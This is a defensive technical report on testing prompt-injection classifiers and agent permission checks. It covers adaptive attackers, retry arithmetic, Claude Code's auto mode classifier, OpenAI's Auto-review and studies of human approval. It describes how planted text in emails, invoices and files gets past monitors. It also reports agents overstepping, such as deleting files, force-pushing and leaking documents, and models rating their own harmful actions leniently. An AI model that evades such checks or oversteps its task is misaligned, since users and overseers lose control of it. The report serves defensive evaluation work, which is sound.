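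## Allowing for attackers who adapt

A deployer's own test measures how often the service detects attacks written in advance. The detection rate will usually be lower against an adaptive attacker, who learns about the target and changes whatever the service blocks. The deployer can't use the fixed test to calculate how much lower.

### What a fixed test leaves out

An attacker who plants text in an invoice chooses every word of it and can send another invoice if the first one fails. They may also be able to test drafts through their own account with the same verdict service, which produces no alerts in the deployer's log. With Sage they don't need an account, because its rules are public. The attack may succeed if the service misses just one attempt.

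Khatri and colleagues argue that a filter outside the model has no more information than the attacker, since both have only the model's input and output text. They cite studies in which up to 100% of attacks got past commercial filters. They propose reading the model's internal states instead, but have not yet tested this against adaptive attackers. Their argument is convincing for a filter that reads only the suspicious text, but weaker for a service that also receives the user's request and a list of approved recipients, which an outside attacker usually doesn't have.

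### How defences fared when the attacks changed

Staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They developed the attacks on some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and tested them on the rest. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, so an attacker may not need detailed knowledge of the deployer's systems.

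In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence and a lot of computing power. Against many published defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Later studies found that much weaker attackers can also do well.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) used a program to adapt attacks automatically. The program gets a small number of attempts, and its only feedback is whether each one succeeds. It has no information about which defence is in place or what the user asked for. The researchers tested it against ten defences on agents built with five different models. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the classifier PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. Four other defences also kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on that agent. Of these five defences, only Progent,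 which applies a policy to each tool call instead of looking for hostile text, remained effective against the adapted attacks.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On one small model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. They ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40 of these, chosen because they were vulnerable, so the choice of cases may explain part of the increase.

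He and colleagues also trained agents to check each step against the user's request, and report that every adaptive attack then succeeded less than 10% of the time. Like Progent's result, this suggests that checking what the agent is about to do works better than checking for suspicious wording. An attacker who keeps rewording a planted text still can't change what the user asked for.

Neither result is a guarantee. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that defences outside the model, such as Progent, have not yet had a standard, independent test against adaptive attackers. Earlier defences had also shown near-zero attack success on fixed collections of attacks before adaptive attacks broke them.

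### The arithmetic of repeated tries

If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a service misses 5% of an attacker's attempts and the agent carries out everything the service misses. The attacker has an even chance of success after about 14 attempts and a 95% chance after 59. If the service misses only 1%, those numbers rise to 69 and 299. The extra attempts are a lot more work for an attacker who writes each email by hand, but little more for one who uses a program.

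Real attempts don't follow the formula exactly. In May 2026 Anthropic published figures for Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and around 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The formula, which assumes independent attempts, would give 9.5% after 100. These figures measure how well the agent's own model resists planted instructions, so a deployer can't use them to predict an external classifier's detection rate.

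The table compares the formula with this and other published results. The Decoder reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model. The newest figures come from Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. CAISI repeated five kinds of attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 25 times each. The tests differ, so the table doesn't rank the models.

| Agent model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Measured success | If attempts were independent | Reported by |
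|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | 80% | nearly 100% | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 5–6% | 9.5% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% | Schneier |

The measured rates are all lower than the formula predicts, mainly because some targets are much easier than others. If an attack never works in 99 of 100 scenarios and works 10% of the time in the other, its average success rate on one attempt is 0.1%. After 100 attempts at each scenario, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the weak one and failed in the others, where repeating the attack doesn't help, so the overall rate is about 1% instead of the 9.5% the formula predicts.

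Learning has the opposite effect, because an adaptive attacker uses each failure to improve the next attempt, so later attempts can have a better chance than the first. The measured rate reflects both effects, and the two published numbers are not enough to separate them. For Opus 4.7, rounding matters as well. A single-attempt rate of 0.055% would also round to 0.1%, and independent attempts at that rate would give 5.4%. The gap for Opus 4.5 is far too large for rounding to explain.

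A deployer should ask for the success rate after a realistic number of attempts, broken down by harmful action. In CAISI's test, the 57% average covered attacks with very different success rates, including getting the agent to send a harmless email to a stranger and getting it to run a malicious program.

One planted text can also get several chances, because the model processes the whole conversation again at every step. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested undefended agents on tasks with four rounds. Attacks succeeded 60.5% of the time when the text arrived in the first round, 15.4% in the second, 5.9% in the third and never in the fourth. Later attacks may have succeeded less often partly because the agent had too few steps left to carry them out. Either way, a deployer who counts hostile emails will underestimate the number of attempts.

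### Two outside tests of makers' own classifiers

Two outside companies have tested the Anthropic classifier that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code's auto mode, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports both tests. The tests are evidence about classifiers built by the makers of agents, and a third-party service could do better or worse.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic on a two-week pilot. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those that had succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on a set that Anthropic never received. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old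 one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The held-out set is the best feature of this test, because Anthropic could not tune the classifier to it. The 7% includes the attacks that Anthropic had received, so the rate on attacks it had not received is probably a little higher. If the classifier had missed 12 of 100 held-out attacks before the changes, it would miss about 8 afterwards, 6 that it had missed before and 2 that it had caught. Anthropic gives no false-block rate with these figures. The before-and-after comparison used the same held-out attacks, so it shows that the improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks, but not how the new version would fare against an attacker who had studied it.

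In the other test, which Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against every agent. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attackers succeeded in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding agent Codex with its Auto-review classifier on.

The comparison needs some caution, partly because one of the two competitors paid for it. The attacks were optimised on Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model that was not in the comparison, so no attack was designed for the agent it was used on. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* found that attacks developed on more resistant models often work on less resistant ones, but not the other way round. An attacker who worked directly on Codex or the newer Claude models could well do better than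 these attacks did. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could change them.

Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would put the true success rate below about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. The limit is about 4% if we count only the 72 different scenarios.

The test also provides little evidence of what auto mode itself contributed, because the Claude models let only 0.09% of attacks succeed on average even with no permission checks, leaving the classifier almost nothing to stop. The Codex figures are more informative because 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without Auto-review. Auto-review cut that rate by about 69%.

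That is far less than a deployer might have expected from OpenAI's own test. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (April 2026) reported in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Auto-review denied 99.3% of harmful actions in an artificial set of prompt-injection cases. The two percentages measure different things, and Auto-review examines only actions that would leave the agent's sandbox. Still, a deployer should not plan around the higher figure. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and report that testers misled it into approving commands.

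### Whether 95% is a failing grade

In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison, who writes often about prompt injection, objected to products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, calling that a failing grade in web security. In September he said the same of 99%, arguing that if an attack has a 1% chance of getting through, "an adversarial attacker will find that attack". Programmers can fix a flaw in ordinary software once they discover it, but a classifier still misses some attacks after every update, though not always the same ones. Willison concludes that the reliable remedy is to remove one of the capabilities that an attack needs.

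The usual reply is that a classifier makes attacks harder and leaves evidence, even if it can't guarantee anything. VentureBeat reported that in a coding environment, an adaptive attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts without Anthropic's safeguards and 2.09% with them. If attempts were independent, the safeguards would raise the average number needed for a success from about 14 to 48.

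The evidence from blocked attempts can be worth more than the extra cost. If a service has a 95% chance of blocking each attempt, independent of the others, only 5% of attackers succeed on their first try. The rest are blocked at least once before they can succeed, which gives the deployer a chance to notice.

Willison's objection holds when attackers can easily make many attempts, one success does lasting damage and nobody is watching. For example, an attacker can send hundreds of messages to an agent that reads every email to a public address and can transfer money, and a single wrong verdict could empty an account. The objection is just as strong if attackers can test their attacks on the same service first, because they may then send the deployer only the version that works. In these cases, even a 99% detection rate does not justify giving the agent a permission that would be unsafe without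 the service.

The reply holds when the attacker risks losing something with each attempt and someone acts on the alerts. For example, an attacker who needs a working employee account for every attempt may lose the account after the first block. The reply also holds for text that someone plants on many websites without a particular target, since its author may never learn which agents blocked it.

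When an agent oversteps by itself, no attacker is searching for the service's weak points. A service that catches 95% of such mistakes in a test will prevent most of the damage, provided the test resembled the agent's real work.

### Limiting retries

A deployer can limit an attacker's retries by stopping a session after several blocks. Claude Code falls back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. According to OpenAI, Codex aborts the current turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. If the check misses 5% of attacks, an attacker has a 14% chance of success with three independent attempts and a 64% chance with twenty.

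Such a limit should rarely interrupt honest work. If a service wrongly blocks 2% of harmless calls at random, three false blocks in a row will occur in fewer than 0.2% of 200-call sessions. Such runs will be more common in practice, because an agent may repeat the same harmless call. A limit on total blocks is less suitable for long sessions, because at the same false-block rate, about half of 1,000-call sessions would reach twenty false blocks. A limit on recent blocks, like the one in Codex, avoids this problem.

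After stopping a session, the deployer should find the document or message that the agent read before the blocks and keep it out of later sessions until a person has looked at it. Otherwise the next session may start with the same planted text. An agent that starts a new session for every incoming email also needs a count of blocks that continues across sessions, or each email will reset it. Counting blocks by sender helps against a careless attacker, but a total for the whole mailbox is harder to avoid because changing the sender's address doesn't affect it.

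These counts should include only real verdicts. Codex reports late replies separately from denials, so that an outage doesn't look like an attack.

The deployer should hide scores from outsiders, along with the reasons for a block, because a score shows whether a failed attempt came close. Hiding scores slows attackers down but doesn't stop them, since the program built by Ma and colleagues needed only a signal that it had succeeded. Some successes can't be hidden, such as a payment that arrives in the attacker's account. But an agent that answers strangers can at least send the same neutral reply whether or not the service blocked something.

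Rehearsal is harder to prevent, since anyone may be able to buy the service and test attacks on it. The deployer can ask the supplier how it checks new customers and whether it looks for accounts that submit many variations of one attack. The deployer's own rules, such as a list of approved bank accounts, also help, because an attacker who buys the service can't practise against them.

Users can reduce the risk by naming the action they want. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often when the user names no action and tells the agent to do whatever a document says. A classifier can check a payment against a request like "Pay this invoice if it matches the order", but it has almost nothing to check against when the request is "Deal with my inbox". A deployer might therefore require a person's approval for any payment or outgoing message that follows from such a vague request.

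### Commissioning a test with fresh attacks

The deployer has to let someone act as an adaptive attacker to find out how the service performs against one, with the supplier's permission and on a copy of the system that contains no real data. The testers should know roughly what an outsider could find out, including the name of the service. They should get the same feedback as a real attacker and enough attempts to learn from it. If they develop attacks on some tasks and measure them on others, as CAISI did, they will not report a trick that works only once.

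The report should give the success rate after one, ten and a hundred attempts for each harmful action, and the number of blocks before the first success. That last number shows how much warning the deployer would have had. If the supplier improves the service, a retest should include attacks that the supplier hasn't received, as in Apollo's pilot, and new ones that the testers develop against the improved version. The retest should also measure false blocks again.

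If no attack succeeds in a test, the deployer needs a comparison before crediting the service. *RAISED* (2026) describes testing defended agents with an automated attacker that made no progress against most of them. The paper does not report this as a sign of security, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". The deployer can have the testers attack the same agent with the service switched off. If they fail then too, either the agent's model resists these attacks by itself or the testers weren't good enough, and the test shows nothing about the service.

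Apollo Research expects such campaigns to recur, for example when a new version of a classifier appears (*Red-teaming auto mode*, 2026). Apollo offers the service and so benefits from repeat campaigns, but an old result is weak evidence about a new classifier. A small organisation that can't pay for outside testers can ask a colleague who didn't set up the agent to spend two days attacking it. If the colleague succeeds, the organisation has found a real weakness, but a more skilled attacker may still succeed where the colleague fails.

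## What the agent's own checks and human approval achieve

Even without an external verdict service, an agent has other protections. Its model may decline to take a harmful action, a classifier from the agent's maker may block it, or a person may refuse to approve it. A verdict service is useful only to the extent that it catches harmful actions these protections miss.

The model, the maker's classifier and the person approving actions each have information that an outside service usually lacks. The model has the user's whole request and the full text of every file and tool result it has read. The classifier runs inside the agent's own software, which can separate the user's messages from everything else. The person knows what they meant by the request, and may know that a database the agent treats as unused belongs to a colleague.

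### The agent model's own judgement

Reading all those files also exposes the model to any instructions planted in them, which it may already be following when it decides whether its next step is safe. Newer models rarely follow planted instructions on a single attempt, but once a model does, its judgement can no longer serve as a check on the attack.

Models also overstep when nobody is attacking them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes about 7,500 runs of four coding agents (Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI) on 500 harmless requests. A run counts as overeager if the agent does something outside the request, such as deleting unrelated files or rewriting settings the user never mentioned. On a set of paired scenarios, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% when the prompt didn't spell out what it was authorised to do, and in none when the prompt did.

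The paper's explanation is that agents react to the wording of the declaration instead of working out the limits of the task. Writing the limits into the prompt can still help a deployer, but only with limits that somebody thought of.

The overeager rate also depends on the model and on whether the agent software asks before continuing. Switching the model within the same software changed the rate by up to 15.9 points. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey that covers the benchmark, reports that OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped much less often than the three more permissive agents.

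### A model that reviews its own action

An easy way to add a check is to ask the agent's model whether the action it has just proposed is safe. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that this makes models too lenient. They had ten models rate actions in a new conversation, where the action was just something to assess, and in the conversation that had produced it, either in the same reply or in answer to a follow-up question. Models tended to rate the same action as safer and more correct in its original conversation.

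In one test, comments planted in a code project led models to write insecure changes. The models were five times more likely to approve those changes when they rated them in the original conversation than in a new one. On ordinary code, the AUC for telling working changes from broken ones fell from 0.99 in a new conversation to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the change in one reply. In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after it had leaked the document.

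Letting models reason for longer did not consistently reduce their leniency. In a new conversation, telling a model that it had written the change made little difference to its rating, so the leniency seems to come from where the action appears in the conversation. Moving the record and the proposed action to a new conversation largely avoids it.

A deployer could easily miss this bias in testing, because it mostly disappears on fixed examples written by another model or a person. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and models released no later than August 2025, so the size of the effect in a long session with a current model is uncertain.

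### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

The best-documented classifier from an agent's maker is the one that replaces human approval in Claude Code's auto mode. It is a separate call to a Claude model, made outside the conversation that produced the actions it reviews. In March 2026 it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's current manual page, *Permission modes*, lists Sonnet 5 as the default classifier model and auto mode as the default for interactive sessions.

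Many calls never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies any rules for allowing an action, refusing it or asking a person. It then approves most read-only actions and file edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo edits afterwards. The classifier receives nearly everything else, mainly shell commands (those typed at a command line), web fetches and calls to outside tools.

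If a user sets a rule allowing every command that starts Python, almost anything could skip the classifier. Auto mode suspends such broad rules and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a project's tests. Anthropic warns that even a narrow rule can let through a destructive option that its author did not foresee, and offers a setting that suspends all allow rules for shell commands.

The exemption for file edits leaves a larger gap. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode with 128 prompts that made the user's aim clear but left the target, the possible damage or the risk unclear. According to besthub.dev's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 93 of the 253 actions that changed something (36.8%) were file edits that bypassed the classifier, so every unsafe edit among them counted as a miss. The agent tended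 to use whatever tool was available, and a check on shell commands did not cover the same change made by editing a file. Because the prompts were deliberately ambiguous, the share may differ in ordinary work.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a one-word answer and is told to block when in doubt. If it flags the call, the model considers the same input again and reasons in writing before it decides. The two stages differ only in their final instruction, so the second can reuse most of the processing from the first. The classifier does not re-examine calls that the first stage clears, so Anthropic set that stage to flag too much.

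When Claude Code itself sends a request to the classifier, it includes the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, it also includes a summary of what would be lost. Claude Code deliberately withholds the agent's explanations, because the agent might use them to argue that the user had "implicitly approved" something.

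The classifier does not receive tool results either, because hostile text usually arrives in them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address for "validation". The classifier never receives the file, but it receives the command that would send the passwords, and the user's messages contain no request for that.

A drawback of this protection is that if the agent tries to cancel a job using a number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

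In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made the classifier worse at judging overreach. Sending it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

A separate scan checks tool results before the agent's model receives them. If a result looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the scan adds a warning but does not remove the text. The model still reads the planted instructions, so the scan is weaker than a block. An attacker has to steer the model despite any warning, then get the resulting action past a classifier that has not read the planted text.

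Agents can also hand part of a task to a second agent. The second agent takes its instructions from the first, so everything it does may look authorised, even if the human user did not consent to it. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the second agent starts, each action while it runs, and its work and report at the end. If the classifier flags the report, the first agent still receives it, with a warning attached.

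After a block, Claude receives a reason and usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person is supposed to take over, but an unattended run may have nobody to do so. In March, Claude Code ended such runs at that point, but the current version refuses the action and lets Claude continue. A deployer who wants an unattended run to stop after repeated blocks now has to arrange that separately.

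### The March 2026 tests

Anthropic published results for three sets of actions, with error rates for the fast filter by itself and for both stages together.

| Test set | Error | After the fast filter | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

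The slower stage removes about 95% of the false blocks, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the fast filter had correctly flagged, including about 39 of the synthetic leaks.

The miss rate for real overreach matters most and is the least precise. The classifier missed about 9 of 52 cases (17%), so the true rate could lie between roughly 9% and 30%. The estimate is also uncertain because Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, which leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's default model, and strengthened the classifier after Apollo Research's attacks, so the current rates are probably different.

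At a false-block rate of 0.4%, 55% of sessions with 200 reviewed calls would have at least one false block if errors are independent. Claude Code makes this tolerable by letting the agent continue, so a false block normally leads to just one retry.

Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories that Anthropic published, reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at the false-block rate given above, false blocks alone would produce that 10% if the average session had 26 reviewed calls. A deployer has to read the blocked calls to find out how many were justified.

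### Mistaking related consent for consent to this action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved one similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as permission for the next. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

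To approve a dangerous action under the current manual, the user has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite. The approval normally covers only that action. A user can also forbid something by saying "don't push", and the agent's belief that circumstances have changed does not lift the ban. But the classifier finds the ban by rereading the conversation, so the ban can be lost when the software compresses a long session, as in the case of the 847 deleted emails. A deny rule in the settings still applies after compression.

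The classifier mostly allows actions that the user has explicitly requested. *Ajar* (2026), an independent study of agent defences, got Claude Code to propose particular calls by placing them in the agent's standing instructions, and recorded the verdicts. When the researchers put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call they presented. This is largely by design, because an explicit request overrides most of the blocking rules. But it also leaves little protection for a user who has been deceived, like the Anthropic employee in the phishing exercise. Anthropic has made an exception for data leaks, which no user message is supposed to authorise.

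### OpenAI's reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how few actions reach OpenAI's Auto-review with an example of 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, where no reviewer examined them. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

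The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overreach cases, while Anthropic's classifier caught about 83% of 52 real ones. These figures don't show which company's check is better, because synthetic cases may be easier to catch. Anthropic's classifier did better on synthetic leaks than on real overreach.

The reviewers also receive different evidence. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, its reviewer typically sees tool results and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and can look up missing facts without changing anything. It could therefore trace a job number to the lookup that produced it. But hostile tool results and the agent's excuses can also reach the reviewer. The narrower input did better in Anthropic's comparison, which tested only Anthropic's own classifier on its own cases.

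Most of these numbers come from the companies that sell the agents. Even after Trajectory Labs' favourable results for auto mode, Willison (2026) wrote that he would like more independent confirmation.

### How people approve

In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Even OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved 99.1% of the requests it received in a sample of real internal traffic.

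There are better signs that people stop paying attention. The same users who refuse 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

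Even an attentive person may lack the information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, approving `python3 setup.py`, which looks like routine installation, authorises whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products whose prompts show even less, asking "Allow this action?" without any context.

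Watching the agent work may not make up for this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that developers who follow an agent's output, interrupting when needed, review its approval requests less closely. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited the agent's actions, so the others may have no record to examine after an incident.

People do better when the prompt describes the consequences in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

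For another group in Yan's study, a model approved 8 harmless actions by itself and sent the other 10, including all 7 overreaching ones, to the person. People still approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions. Cutting the number of prompts from 18 to 10 did not make them stricter. An "ask" verdict is therefore much weaker than a block, even when the classifier correctly flags an action.

Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. Among people who decided on every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but would suit many travellers. Only 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Users can be happy to allow an action that goes beyond their original request, so the study's blocking rates understate how well people protect what they care about.

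Yan also had 35 people write standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, leaving most of the decisions for later. This group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Yan recruited some of its members after random assignment ended, so the comparison with the other groups is less reliable. Still, a deployer who wants a rule to stop an action has to choose "never".

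### People and the classifier on the same commands

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a direct comparison. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with Claude Code. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

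The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and that it allowed 6 that they had refused. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
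| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the person and the classifier had made mistakes independently, about 100 commands would have gotten past both (116 × 910 / 1,053). The actual number was 110. People refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed.

Together, a person and the classifier would therefore have had a miss rate of 10.4%, compared with 11.0% for the classifier alone and 86.4% for a person alone. This estimate assumes that people behave the same when they know about the classifier. Someone who knows that it has already cleared a command might examine the command even less closely.

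The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Tiredness explains only part of the result, because even the testers' early rate was low.

The study probably understates what a person can do. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. They also lacked a real user's main advantage, knowing the project and its purpose. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it does not report false-block rates for the study. A check that blocks more dangerous commands may also block more harmless ones.

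Yan's participants, who blocked 59.6% of overreach, had fewer decisions to make and could understand the descriptions they were given. The two studies also used different actions, so comparing them doesn't show how much the descriptions helped. But both give a deployer reason not to rely on a person reading raw commands all day.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model then graded each session on how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that rated at least 7 out of 10 for severity, a range that includes deleting rows from a production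 database. In auto mode, the share was 2.4%.

The difference may be real, but users chose the mode themselves, so this was not a controlled experiment. Anthropic recommends reviewing high-stakes changes to production systems by hand, and some customers do. Vorwerck reports that a cloud engineer at Gusto leaves auto mode and checks every call when a session touches production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm simply because the work is more dangerous.

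The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems flag harmless auto mode sessions more readily than harmless manual ones, a smaller share of the flagged auto mode sessions will be harmful, even if auto mode prevents no harm. A model did the grading, and its mistakes could skew the comparison in either direction.

A deployer with many similar sessions could compare the two modes more fairly by assigning sessions to them at random and hiding the mode from the people who grade the results. The comparison should exclude work that could do lasting damage, where a person who knows the system and has time to think can still help.

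## Combining the external verdict with the agent's own checks

When the verdict service blocks a tool call that the agent's own checks would allow, the block may be a false alarm, or the agent may have missed something. A deployer who has tested both checks can calculate how much each verdict changes the probability that the call is harmful, though neither verdict is conclusive.

### How much one verdict changes

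In a hypothetical example, an agent makes 100,000 tool calls, of which 100 are harmful. The service blocks 90 of the harmful calls (90%) and 999 of the harmless ones (1%), so only 90 of its 1,089 blocks (8.3%) are correct. Of the 98,911 calls it allows, 10 are harmful, or about one in 9,900.

Bayes' rule gives the same results and works for any base rate. It is easiest to use with odds, the number of harmful calls for each harmless one:

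odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

A verdict's likelihood ratio is its probability on a harmful call divided by its probability on a harmless one. For a block it is 0.90 / 0.01, or 90. For an allow it is 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.1. The odds of harm start at 1 to 999. A block raises them to 90 to 999, which is a probability of 8.3%, and an allow lowers them to about 1 to 9,890. So a block makes harm over eighty times as likely, but the call is still probably harmless.

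If the agent has just read a stranger's email, perhaps one in 100 of its next calls is harmful. Then 48% of blocked calls would be harmful, compared with about one in 980 allowed calls.

An adaptive attacker changes the likelihood ratios. If the attacker cuts the detection rate to 50%, the ratio for an "allow" verdict rises to about 0.5, so that verdict only halves the odds of harm.

A score, such as Datadog's overall threat score, can give more information than a yes or no. The deployer can calculate a likelihood ratio for each range of scores by comparing how often harmful and harmless test calls fall into it. If 5% of harmful calls and 0.5% of harmless ones score between 0.4 and 0.6, a score in that range multiplies the odds that the call is harmful by ten. Measuring every range takes many more test calls than measuring one threshold.

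### Adding the agent's own check

Suppose the agent's own check blocks 80% of harmful calls and 0.5% of harmless ones. Its likelihood ratios are 160 for a block and about 0.2 for an allow. If the two checks err independently, the 100,000 calls divide as follows.

| Verdicts | Harmful calls | Harmless calls | Chance that such a call is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both block | 72 | 5 | 94% |
| Only the service blocks | 18 | 994 | 1.8% |
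| Only the own check blocks | 8 | 495 | 1.6% |
| Both allow | 2 | 98,406 | 0.002% |

A deployer who blocks every call that either check flags misses only 2% of harmful calls, but also blocks about 1.5% of harmless ones. A deployer who blocks only the calls that both checks flag makes about 5 false blocks in total, but catches only 72% of harmful calls, fewer than either check would catch alone.

These results assume that the two checks make errors independently. If the agent's own check instead misses 6 of the 10 harmful calls that the service missed, its overall detection rate can still be 80%, but 6% of harmful calls now get past both checks, three times as many as before. Blocking only the calls that both checks flag works slightly better than before, because both now catch the same 76 of the 100 harmful calls.

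False blocks can overlap too. If half of the 500 harmless calls that the agent's own check blocks are also blocked by the service, blocking every call that either one flags stops about 1,250 harmless calls instead of 1,494. But a flag from both becomes much weaker evidence of harm. Both would flag 76 harmful calls and 250 harmless ones, so they would be right 23% of the time when they agree to block, instead of 94%.

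### Why two checks miss the same calls

Two checks that run on the same language model are likely to share its weaknesses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of over 350 models. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made the same errors more often, but so did highly accurate models from different companies.

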